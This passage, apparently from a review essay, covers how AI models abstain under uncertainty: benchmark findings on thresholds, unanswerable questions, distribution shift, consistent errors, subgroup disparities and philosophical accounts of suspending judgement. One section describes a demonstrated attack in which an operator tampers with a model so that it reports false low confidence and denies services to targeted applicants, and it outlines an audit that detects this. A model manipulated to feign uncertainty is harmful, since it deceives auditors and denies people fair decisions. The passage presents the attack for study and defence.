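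These results come from one training method, mostly on one model. At a threshold of 0.75, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.088 points higher on the penalty scale than always abstaining after the same training, and 0.054 points lower without it. Moon ran that test only once, on 500 questions, but it shows that such training can sometimes work at a threshold the model hasn't seen.

### The "Unknown" option

In Moon's study, naming an abstention made models use it. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that even a meaningless option can have this effect. They gave three commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 1,000 logic problems from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem lists facts and a conclusion, and the model decides whether the conclusion is true or false. They then repeated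 the problems with "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer.

When "Unknown" was added as a third option, average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, accuracy fell from 62% to 23%. On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Renaming the option "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed how often the models chose it by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the truth value and would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

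To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues took the problems on which they had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got 66% right. Since a coin toss would get 50%, this doesn't mean that they knew two-thirds of the answers. If a model knows the answer to a share α of the problems and guesses on the rest, it gets α + (1 − α)/2 right, so

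α = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32.

By this estimate, the models could have solved about a third of the problems they declined. Ling and colleagues also used a classifier to identify the conclusion each model had reached in its written reasoning before choosing "Unknown". It found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%, which is too close to an even split to add much evidence. They accept that the argument depends on the repeated problems.

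The drop in accuracy makes the abstentions look worse than they were. Out of every 1,000 problems with the option available, the models got about 595 right and 60 wrong and chose "Unknown" on 345. Their selective risk was therefore 9%, compared with an error rate of 21% without the option. When the forced answers are included, the error capture rate is 0.66, the correct-answer retention is 0.72 and J is 0.38. The option made the models withhold many answers they could have given, but they chose which ones to withhold far better than chance. Withholding answers that are right 66% of the time would be the correct policy at a threshold of 0.75, but the models were given no stakes from which to determine whether that threshold applied.

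It is also unclear whether choosing "Unknown" was an abstention. In both datasets, "Unknown" is the correct label for a conclusion that the facts neither prove nor disprove. Ling and colleagues left those problems out of the main test, but a model that failed to find a proof could still have concluded that none existed. "Unknown" would then be a wrong answer to the logic problem, which is a failure of the generator, not the gate. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models answered at least 94.6% of the time that the problem was objectively unanswerable, rather than that they were unable to solve it. They also chose it more often on problems that needed longer proofs, and rarely on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as medicine, where it isn't a natural answer. These results fit a wrong answer at least as well as a decision to abstain.

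### Do larger models respond to the stakes?

The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric study, which used the same rule, all abstained more as the threshold rose. GPT-4o and the other models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment did too, though not at the right points. These models differ from Moon's 12 checkpoints most obviously in size, and there is some evidence that size matters. In the test that supplied the probability, the larger model responded more in each of three families, and OLMo 2's response rose from 0.01 at 7 billion parameters to 0.25 at 32 billion. Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and found that training a model to follow instructions greatly increased the use of "Unknown" in the two smaller sizes but barely increased it in the two larger ones.

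But size can't be the whole explanation. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini and the very large DeepSeek-V3.2, with stated penalties of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure. The models' abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they got most of the questions wrong. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence in deciding didn't help either. At penalties of 10 or more, which require a confidence of at least 91%, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, and its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied only 26% of the time.

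When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards, all ten scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at those penalties, but still below zero, the score for always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, rising from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The improvement shows that abstaining more was better than answering nearly everything, but it doesn't show that stated confidence could be used to identify answers worth giving.

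GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, so it can change its behaviour when told to. Perhaps models more readily follow a direct instruction, such as Kalai and colleagues' rule to abstain below a given probability, than work out from a penalty when to abstain. However, Kalai and colleagues report similar results from a small test with penalties. The two studies also used different questions, and Kalai and colleagues' four models were mostly larger than those in the other study.

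Reasoning before answering is another possible explanation, since the four frontier models all reason at length. Moon tested a reasoning version of OLMo 3 on 100 questions, and its abstention rate rose from 35% to 38% when the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.9, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough in a model of that size, but it might matter more in a larger one.

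A model's score doesn't show whether it abstains because of the stakes. On SimpleQA at a penalty of 3, GPT-5 averaged −0.31 points a question. The released OLMo 3 averaged −0.36 on 200 questions from a related set, where it abstained on 88% and got all 24 of its answers wrong. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 on Moon's easier questions, well above the 0 for always abstaining, because it knew many of the answers and withheld some of the others. But it wasn't following the threshold, since its abstention rate fell from 40% to 37% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

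Kalai and colleagues report that total abstention rose, which meets the first condition. Their published results don't show whether the frontier models also met the second by declining at 0.9 every question they had declined at 0.5. A better test would give several sizes of the same model the same questions at every threshold and track each question individually.

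## Where do gates stop tracking reliability?

A gate that works well on one set of questions can fail on another, and the right fix depends on the cause. The system may have no information about whether an answer is right, its confidence signal may be misleading because wrong answers get high scores, or it may have a good signal but not use it when deciding whether to answer. A different prompt or extra training might get a model to use a signal it already has, but a prompt can't supply a signal that is missing.

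### Questions with no answer

A dog owner might ask how much prednisone to give at 5 mg/kg without saying what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions leave out a necessary fact, like the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or ask about something that has changed since the model's training. The researchers made unanswerable versions of three sets of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

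Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that abstained on everything would have perfect recall, so they also checked precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. Precision was generally high, so indiscriminate abstention doesn't explain the results. Another language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and it was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample.

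Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama 3.1's average recall was about the same with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Greater accuracy didn't reliably raise recall either. More accurate models abstained more often on school mathematics problems with missing facts, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training.

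Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such training usually raises accuracy. This comparison covers only two pairs, but other results agree. The developers of Tülu 3 released versions from each stage of training, and abstention recall fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models tended to do worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions did better at abstaining. This pattern came mainly from four of the pairs.

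The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. In those cases, the model had a signal of uncertainty but didn't act on it. When a model answered without expressing doubt, the test can't show whether it lacked that signal or didn't act on it.

Recognising an unanswerable question is also a different task from predicting one's own errors. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that *AbstentionBench* classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable. A model is therefore expected to answer every answerable question, even one it would get wrong. If it abstains on a difficult integral because it would probably make a mistake, it follows Chow's rule but loses precision on the benchmark.

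### Removing the right option

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions offered the option "I abstain from answering". The table shows four of the models, and its last column gives approximate figures calculated from the published scores.

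| | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed | Accuracy on attempted questions, right option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

Across all eight models, removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had picked the right option 58% of the time. When that option was removed, it nearly always picked a wrong one instead of abstaining.

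When the right option was present, ChatGPT Astra gave about 34 right answers and only 3 wrong ones per 100 questions. It probably withheld many right answers too, but we can't tell how many because it was never forced to guess. When the right option was removed, it still chose a wrong answer 26% of the time. The models' confidence probably reflects which option is most plausible, not whether any option is right. That kind of confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones when one option is right, but it is misleading when none is.

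The test relied on automated checks, without expert review, to decide which options were right and wrong. The increase in abstention was clearly distinguishable from chance only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

Retrieved documents can mislead a model in a similar way. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), models answered questions about a player's situation in a game, using passages found by a search system. Ten models abstained on an average of about 51% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers tested one of them, Command A, with six search methods. Accuracy rose from 64.8% with the weakest method to 71.2% with the strongest, but correct abstention fell from 77.3% to 67.0%. Better search finds passages that more closely resemble the question, and the model may take that resemblance as evidence that the passages contain an answer.

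*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) also found that models that plan a robot's actions from an image and an instruction often fail to abstain. Six models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT 5.4 family, larger models abstained about as often as smaller ones, and setting GPT 5.4 to reason more made it abstain less.

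### Doubts that never reach the answer

The clearest evidence that models ignore a signal comes from a test with simulated videos. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of cases made with a physics simulator. The model can work out the answer to one case in each pair from the video, but a single change makes that impossible in the other. For example, a wall hides a collision, the video stops while dice are still tumbling, or the question asks about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

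The main score multiplies a model's accuracy on the answerable cases by J. Here, J is the model's abstention rate on unanswerable cases minus its abstention rate on answerable ones. If J is negative, the score is 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 16 models, at only 0.29. It got 63% of the answerable cases right and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones.

The researchers then told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstentions rose from 30% to 83% on unanswerable cases but only from 1.5% to 4.2% on answerable ones, and its accuracy stayed at 72%. In Moon's study of stated thresholds, naming an abstention made models withhold nearly everything. Here, Gemini's abstentions increased mostly where abstaining was correct, so it must already have been able to recognize many of those cases. The instruction worked less well on the small model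 Gemma 4 E4B, whose abstentions on answerable cases rose from 2.8% to 25.6%.

Pramono and colleagues also looked for the signal inside three open models. They trained a probe on each model's activations to distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases of one kind, then tested it on another kind. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 over 12 such tests and averaged 0.79. The best result came from training on videos with a hidden event and testing on complete videos with an impossible question, so the probe can't have relied on seeing a wall. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best layer for each test.

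The AUROC stayed about the same when measured using only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway. The model's activations contained information that these cases were unanswerable, but the model still answered them. Li and Gu found the same kind of failure in text.

Reasoning had mixed effects in this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 4 to 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable cases when it reasoned first. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did worse than the ordinary version, abstaining on 72% of one set of impossible questions compared with 82%. In about a quarter of the invented answers the researchers examined, its reasoning had expressed doubt, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. Pramono and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from training that rewards confident, fluent reasoning and doesn't penalise speculation.

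### When conditions change

A gate can also fail under distribution shift, when the data a system receives in use differs from its training data. The shift can make the model less accurate, make its confidence score worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, or both.

Software that detects malicious Android apps has this problem constantly, because both malicious and legitimate apps keep changing. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on 30 months of later apps, up to December 2024. Each month, they updated the detectors with correct labels for 400 more apps. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. They measured ranking separately with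 AUROC.

| Detector and confidence score | Average F1 | Change in F1 per month | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | −0.93 points | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Random forest | 37.8% | −0.82 points | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| HCC, class probability | 39.1% | −1.04 points | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with known apps | 39.1% | −1.04 points | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Detection got worse for every detector in the study, and ranking got worse for most. The two HCC rows show that these are separate problems. Both rows use the same predictions and so have the same errors. The score based on the model's class probabilities ranked those errors about as well at the end as at the start, but the score that compared each app with known examples ended slightly below 0.5, the value expected from random ranking.

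Ranking can get worse while detection improves. On another collection of apps, with only 50 new labels a month, the F1 of a detector called DeepDrebin rose by 1.81 points a month while its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. A developer who monitored only F1 would have missed the gate's failure.

The signal in these cases is often misleading. One method, CADE, is based on the assumption that errors will occur on apps that look unlike the training data, but many of its errors were on apps that looked typical. Similarly, a familiar name can lead a language model to answer a question about a person even when it has little information about them. The best detector, DRMD, had a 13% error rate on the 1% of apps with its highest confidence scores, which was higher than its error rate on all apps. In 9 of the 16 combinations of detector and confidence score, withholding the least confident predictions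 lowered the F1 of the rest.

In medical imaging, a threshold can fail while the ranking still contains useful information. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) trained networks to recognise eye diseases in photographs from two hospitals in Bangladesh, then tested them on photographs taken elsewhere. On the diseases shared with one outside collection, a combination of three networks was right on 93.7% of the original hospitals' test images and 68.4% of the outside images. For a second collection, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.5%.

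On images from the original hospitals, the combined networks wrongly gave about 6% of healthy eyes a higher score for glaucoma than for health. On a collection called REFUGE, they did this for 76%. The AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones (not right answers from wrong ones) was still 0.81 on REFUGE, so diseased eyes usually scored higher for glaucoma than healthy ones. Adding a network that specialised in the optic disc raised the AUROC to 0.89, but the system still misclassified 59% of healthy eyes as glaucoma.

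An operator could have moved the threshold, but only with labelled images from the new source. A threshold that correctly cleared 90% of healthy eyes in the original data cleared only 26% in REFUGE. With a threshold chosen from REFUGE's own labels to clear 90% of healthy eyes, the system with the specialist network would have caught 70% of the glaucoma cases. Moon's external threshold had the same weakness when it was moved from one set of trivia questions to another. On a third glaucoma collection, G1020, the AUROC was only about 0.51, so no threshold would have helped.

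Image classifiers' confidence scores may also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones after a shift. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.815 on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, using the network's highest class probability, the usual confidence score for such classifiers. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured 0.923 for the same kind of score on undamaged CIFAR-10 images. The two studies used different networks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the damage weakens the ranking.

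A change in the mixture of images can also lower AUROC by itself, a problem that *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) analyses. Suppose half of a test's images are clear, with a 10% error rate, and half are noisy, with a 60% error rate. A gate gives every clear image the same high score and every noisy image the same low score. Its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group, but its AUROC over the whole test is 0.77, because most of the errors are on noisy images. If the camera then produces only noisy images, AUROC falls to 0.5, because the gate only distinguishes noisy images from clear ones.

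Better confidence scores may prevent some of these failures. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that an image can change the network's internal features in ways that barely affect the highest class probability, so that score can miss them. Their alternative ranked errors at least as well in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data, and it helped most on images that differed naturally from the training data. But adding internal information doesn't always help. When Gogulapati combined ordinary confidence scores with a simple measure of how unusual an image's features were, AUROC on undamaged images fell from 0.924 to 0.881.

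### Errors a model makes every time

Many gates for language models, including semantic entropy and Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, rely on agreement between repeated answers. These gates catch errors that vary from one answer to the next, but a model that says "Sydney" all ten times when asked for Australia's capital gets the same semantic entropy as one that says "Canberra" all ten times.

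Such errors limit what an agreement gate can achieve. Suppose that, in the running example, 300 of the 600 right answers and 100 of the 400 wrong ones are the same every time. A gate that releases only answers with perfect agreement would release 400 answers, 25% of them wrong. No stricter threshold can lower that error rate, because all 400 have the same score.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well several confidence scores detect repeated errors. They counted an error as repeated if 15 more samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They made some test sets where every wrong answer was repeated and others where every wrong answer varied across samples. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

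| Confidence score | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes of that model and a second one | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free score for detecting errors that vary, but among the worst for detecting repeated ones. The way Tan and colleagues selected the errors almost guarantees this result. Every repeated error has perfect agreement, while some correct answers don't, so AUROC can easily fall below 0.5. The results for the other scores are more informative because the selection didn't use those scores. These scores also did worse on repeated errors, so the model's probabilities and activations contain less information about repeated errors than about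 errors that vary.

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. A second model reads the first one's answer, and another probe uses the second model's activations to help judge whether the answer is right. This works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes, so the second model can provide a signal that the first one lacks. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error.

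The problem doesn't seem to go away in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up more of a larger model's mistakes, so an agreement gate can catch a smaller share of the total. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may differ. Training for accuracy could have a similar effect, since it often lowered AUROC in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

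### When abstention helps some groups and harms others

A gate can reduce the overall error rate while making errors more common for some groups. Erik Jones and colleagues reported in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021) that abstention tended to widen existing accuracy gaps between groups on five image and text datasets. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

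The problem often arises when a model has learned a shortcut. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise water birds partly by the water behind them. It will then often be confidently wrong about water birds photographed on land. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 photographs.

| | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 720 | 20 |
| Unsure and right | 90 | 20 |
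| Unsure and wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Confident and wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy if it withholds unsure answers | 96% | 33% |

Withholding the unsure answers raises overall accuracy from 85% to 91%. But for birds on an unusual background, the unsure answers were right half the time and the confident ones only a third of the time, so the gate withholds the more accurate answers. The accuracy gap between the groups grows from 50 percentage points to 63. The confidence signal is useful for most photographs, but the overall accuracy figure doesn't show that it is misleading for this minority.

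Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the shortcut affects the generator's answers as well as its confidence. Jones and colleagues instead trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before abstaining. Abstaining then improved those models' accuracy for each group.

Tests of language models rarely check for this effect. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reviews four recent efforts to reward or report abstention, including those by Kalai, Jackson, and Mohamadi and their respective colleagues, and none of the four compares abstention across subgroups. A chatbot could therefore have low selective risk overall while giving confident errors, or needless abstentions, mostly to people who ask about less familiar places or write in less common languages.

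### Confidence lowered on purpose

An operator can also deliberately make the signal misleading. Suppose a lender uses a model to assess applications and rejects or delays any the model is unsure about. A dishonest lender could alter the model to report low confidence for applicants the lender wants to turn away, then present the decision as caution. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) showed that such an attack is practical. Stephan Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes it as a way to deny people services "under the guise of uncertainty".

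The usual measures of a gate could easily miss the attack. Selective risk can stay low because the lender withholds predictions about the targeted applicants. Overall coverage may barely change if the targeted group is small.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a two-part audit. The auditor first compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference set of cases. If the model reports 60% confidence on a group of cases but gets 90% of them right, its confidence is too low. The lender could try to pass this check by giving the auditor false confidence scores, so the second part uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the scores came from the model it actually uses without revealing the model.

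The audit can detect the distortion only if the reference set contains enough people like those the lender has targeted. It also can't establish intent, because a model can be underconfident about a group even when nobody has tampered with the model. The applicants are harmed either way, so an auditor has reason to require a correction without proving intent.

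## Is withholding an answer a verdict, or a decision about a verdict?

A lender who makes a model report false doubt can leave its predictions unchanged and alter only which ones people rely on. René Descartes made much the same distinction in 1641, in the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*. He held that the intellect presents an idea and the will then affirms it, denies it or withholds judgment. He thought error arises because the will extends further than the intellect, so people assent to things they don't clearly understand. In these terms, a verdict is the answer a faculty such as sight or memory produces, before any decision to rely on it. Descartes's intellect corresponds to the generator and his will to the gate.

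Descartes set a very high threshold for assent in the search for truth, though not in everyday decisions. He thought that someone who assents without a clear perception is at fault even if the answer is right, and that knowing a view is mere conjecture is reason enough not to affirm it. Under Chow's rule, that puts the threshold t close to 1, however serious or minor an error would be. He also thought that a very clear perception gives the will an overwhelming inclination to assent, so perception and assent are distinct in his account but not independent.

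### Having no opinion, refraining and suspending

Holding back can mean several things. A person who has never wondered how many moons Saturn has holds no belief about the number, but hasn't withheld anything either. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, distinguishes this from being undecided, where someone has considered at least two possible answers and settled on none. Suspending judgement goes further, because the person commits to that indecision in some way. Wagner gives four examples:

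- Uriah, an amateur astronomer, reads several theories about what came before the Big Bang, finds none convincing and keeps reading. He is undecided but has committed to nothing.
- Agnes, a physicist, has worked on the same question for decades. She concludes that science will never settle it and stops looking.
- Jane, a juror, is inclined to think the defendant guilty after the first of four witnesses, but decides not to make up her mind until she has heard the others.
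- Luke, a lay judge, believes what he heard on an illegally obtained recording. He sets that belief aside and considers the case as if he were undecided about it.

Agnes, Jane and Luke all suspend judgement in Wagner's sense. McGrath's *Being Neutral* uses narrower definitions. Refraining from judgement means intentionally not judging, and suspending judgement means putting it off until later or until some condition holds. Agnosticism is a state of mind in which a person's confidence is too middling for belief or disbelief. Agnes isn't putting anything off, so McGrath would call her agnostic but wouldn't say she suspends judgement.

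These distinctions matter because a reason to put off judgement need not be a reason to be less confident. McGrath borrows a case from Mark Schroeder in which a patient has suspicious skin spots. Earlier spots were harmless, so these probably are too, but a definitive test result will arrive in a few days. The coming result is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't make the spots any more likely to be cancer. In another case, the only document about whether a politician ordered a prisoner's torture is about to be destroyed, and given what it contains, the accusation is about 50% likely to be true. That is a reason to be agnostic but not to wait, because the evidence will never improve.

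Chow's rule can represent the difference. Agnosticism depends on p, the probability that an answer is right, while the decision to wait also depends on t, the value of withholding the answer. Suppose the patient is 90% sure that the spots are harmless. If withholding judgement is worth 0.5 points, the patient should judge now. If waiting leads to a certain answer and the delay subtracts only 0.02 points, withholding is worth 0.98 and the patient should wait, although p is still 0.9.

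A language model's "I don't know" could correspond to any of these attitudes. A model that abstains and then runs a search has put the question off, as Jane does, but one that abstains and stops has not. An evaluator who scores only the first reply gives both models the same credit, even if one goes on to find the answer.

### Sosa's archer and the eye test

Ernest Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, gives the most developed account of suspension as a decision about a verdict. It belongs to a theory that evaluates beliefs as we evaluate an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill rather than because a lucky gust of wind corrected it. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence.

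An archer in a competition has to shoot when the turn comes, but a hunter also chooses which shots to take. In *Judgment and Agency*, a book from the same year, Sosa describes a hunter, Diana, who shoots a rabbit in twilight fog after drinking a lot of wine. She is still skilled enough to make the shot, so it is apt. But she wrongly thinks she will probably miss, so her success doesn't reflect good judgement about which shots to take.

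Sosa separates guesses from judgements in the same way. A guess aims only at the truth, as when a quiz contestant picks an answer at random for a chance at the prize. A judgement aims at reaching the truth through competence. Before judging, a person should therefore assess the risk, which depends on their skill, present condition (such as being awake and sober) and situation (such as the light). If the risk is too high, they should suspend judgement.

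In Sosa's view, a person who suspends judgement on a question neither affirms nor denies an answer, and this counts as suspension because they intend to do neither. That intention is second-order, meaning that it concerns the person's own judgements rather than what the question is about.

*Judgment and Agency* also describes a patient who can identify letters reliably but would not answer with confidence unless required to. The patient is reading an eye chart aloud. As the letters shrink, the patient reaches a line where they can't confidently tell an E from an F, but they keep naming letters because the test requires it. Without knowing it, they get every letter on that line right, year after year.

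The technician is in effect collecting forced answers. If the patient had been free to say "I can't tell", they might have given no answers for that line, and an optician who counted only volunteered answers would have underestimated the patient's eyesight. After training, Che and colleagues' small language model similarly withheld answers to easy questions that it still got right when forced to answer. The causes may differ, because the patient had lost confidence, while the experiment showed only that the model had become less willing to answer.

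Sosa counts the patient's guesses as a low grade of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge. It requires a reliable ability but no assessment of that ability. Reflective knowledge also requires a competent assessment. One objection is that people who regard their answers as guesses have a reason not to trust them, which prevents the answers from being knowledge. Both sides can still agree that the patient's eyesight is good and that the patient's estimate of it is wrong, which is all an evaluator needs to decide which part to fix.

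### Does withholding require thoughts about one's own competence?

*A Simpler Model of Judgment*, a response to Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations*, argues that his account "risks over-intellectualizing" judgement. If every judgement aims at reaching the truth through competence, then a person needs the concept of succeeding through competence to judge that it is raining, but most people make such judgements without it. The paper proposes that a judgement is just an attempt to answer a question correctly.

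The paper also raises a possible regress. If an attempt to answer is competent only when a second-order competence guides it, the second-order attempt would seem to need guidance from a third-order competence, and so on. According to the paper, Sosa replied in conversation that we can demand only what is reasonable of people who judge, so the regress never starts. The paper responds that a reasonable demand also wouldn't require everyone to have the concept of aptness.

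The more complicated aim, being right through competence, also fails to separate judgements from guesses. A theorist making an educated guess has that aim too, at least to some degree. The theorist just lacks confidence, and people can be confident about their competence without aiming at it.

Under the simpler model, we can still evaluate suspension by looking at the method a person uses to answer a question. Suppose someone asks a neighbour whether there is traffic on the bridge. Asking the neighbour may produce a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. We can criticise this method for producing too many wrong answers or too few right ones, without assuming that the person thought about competence. Evaluators treat a gate in much the same way when they measure the errors it catches and the right answers it keeps.

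Sosa's best defence is that second-order intentions can be subconscious. A driver absorbed in conversation brakes at a red light intentionally, following a policy without thinking about it. People may assess their risk of error just as automatically. *Epistemic Explanations* similarly appeals to implicit awareness, but *A Simpler Model of Judgment* replies that even when such an aim is implicit, it requires a sophisticated understanding of what competence would involve.

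The defence makes automatic risk assessment plausible, but it also weakens the case for the more complicated aim. If a person needs only to be sensitive to the risk of error, the simpler model can explain that too. A threshold on a confidence score is sensitive to that risk and involves no concept of competence.

Chrisman and Hubbs (2025), in *Epistemic normativity as autotelic*, reject the archery comparison itself. We judge a baker's work by whether it produces the intended loaf, and a chess move by whether it helps bring about checkmate, even if the player isn't thinking about checkmate. Chrisman and Hubbs call such evaluations heterotelic, because the standard is something other than a conception of the activity itself. They think the norms for judgement and suspension are autotelic, meaning that the standard comes from what it is to judge or suspend.

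If they are right, counting the errors a gate prevents doesn't settle whether withholding was justified in the philosophical sense. The count is still useful to a hospital or a bank, which has a goal outside the activity, namely avoiding harm from wrong answers.

### Why reliability ignores suspension

According to process reliabilism, a theory Alvin Goldman introduced in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs, as careful observation does and wishful thinking does not. Goldman later noted that this measure "ignores suspensions of judgment". Accuracy on attempted questions has the same gap, because it leaves out the questions a model declines to answer.

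Tang, in *Reliabilism and the Suspension of Belief*, uses two imaginary people to show that how reliably someone forms beliefs doesn't determine whether they suspend judgement at the right times. Sceptical Sue believes something only if her evidence guarantees it. Nearly all her beliefs are true, so her way of forming them is reliable, but she suspends judgement on many things that she has excellent reason to believe. Credulous Callum suspends judgement when the evidence is evenly balanced, but otherwise believes whichever side is ahead, even slightly. His suspensions are justified, although his way of forming beliefs is unreliable.

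In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman distinguished reliability from power, which is roughly the capacity to produce true answers to the questions a person wants to answer. Power captures part of Sue's problem, because she has high reliability but low power. If power is measured as the share of all questions answered correctly, it is the same as a benchmark's accuracy score and gives no credit for suspending judgment instead of making an error.

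Tang considers a proposal with the same fault. It evaluates a process by the share of true beliefs among all its results, including suspensions. Suppose one person believes ten truths and ten falsehoods, while another believes the same ten truths and suspends judgement on the falsehoods. Both score 10 out of 20, although the second person has avoided ten errors.

A more promising proposal gives suspension a value between those of a true and a false belief. One version uses the Brier score, treating belief as 100% confidence and suspension as 50%. The penalty is then 0 for a true belief, 1 for a false belief and 0.25 for a suspension. A belief with probability p of being true has an average penalty of 1 − p, so believing is better than suspending only if p is above 0.75. Goldman has used values of 1 for a true belief, 0.5 for a suspension and 0 for a false belief, which puts the threshold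 at 0.5. Both schemes are therefore versions of Chow's rule with different values of t.

Tang rejects this proposal because it evaluates beliefs and suspensions together. Suppose Sue considers 100 propositions, believes 10 truths and suspends judgement on the rest. Her average penalty is 0.225, worse than the 0.10 of someone who believes 90 truths and 10 falsehoods. Her excessive caution elsewhere would count against her 10 beliefs, even though they are all true. Evaluators of language models face the same problem when they use a single score to judge both a model's answers and its abstentions.

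Tang's preferred account evaluates suspensions separately. A person justifiably suspends judgement on a proposition if two conditions hold: the proposition's objective probability, given the evidence behind the suspension, is neither very high nor very low, and the person has no fuller evidence that would change that probability. For example, somebody who only sees a coin tossed can justifiably suspend judgement on whether it landed heads, but somebody who also sees how it landed can't ignore that and appeal to the 50% chance.

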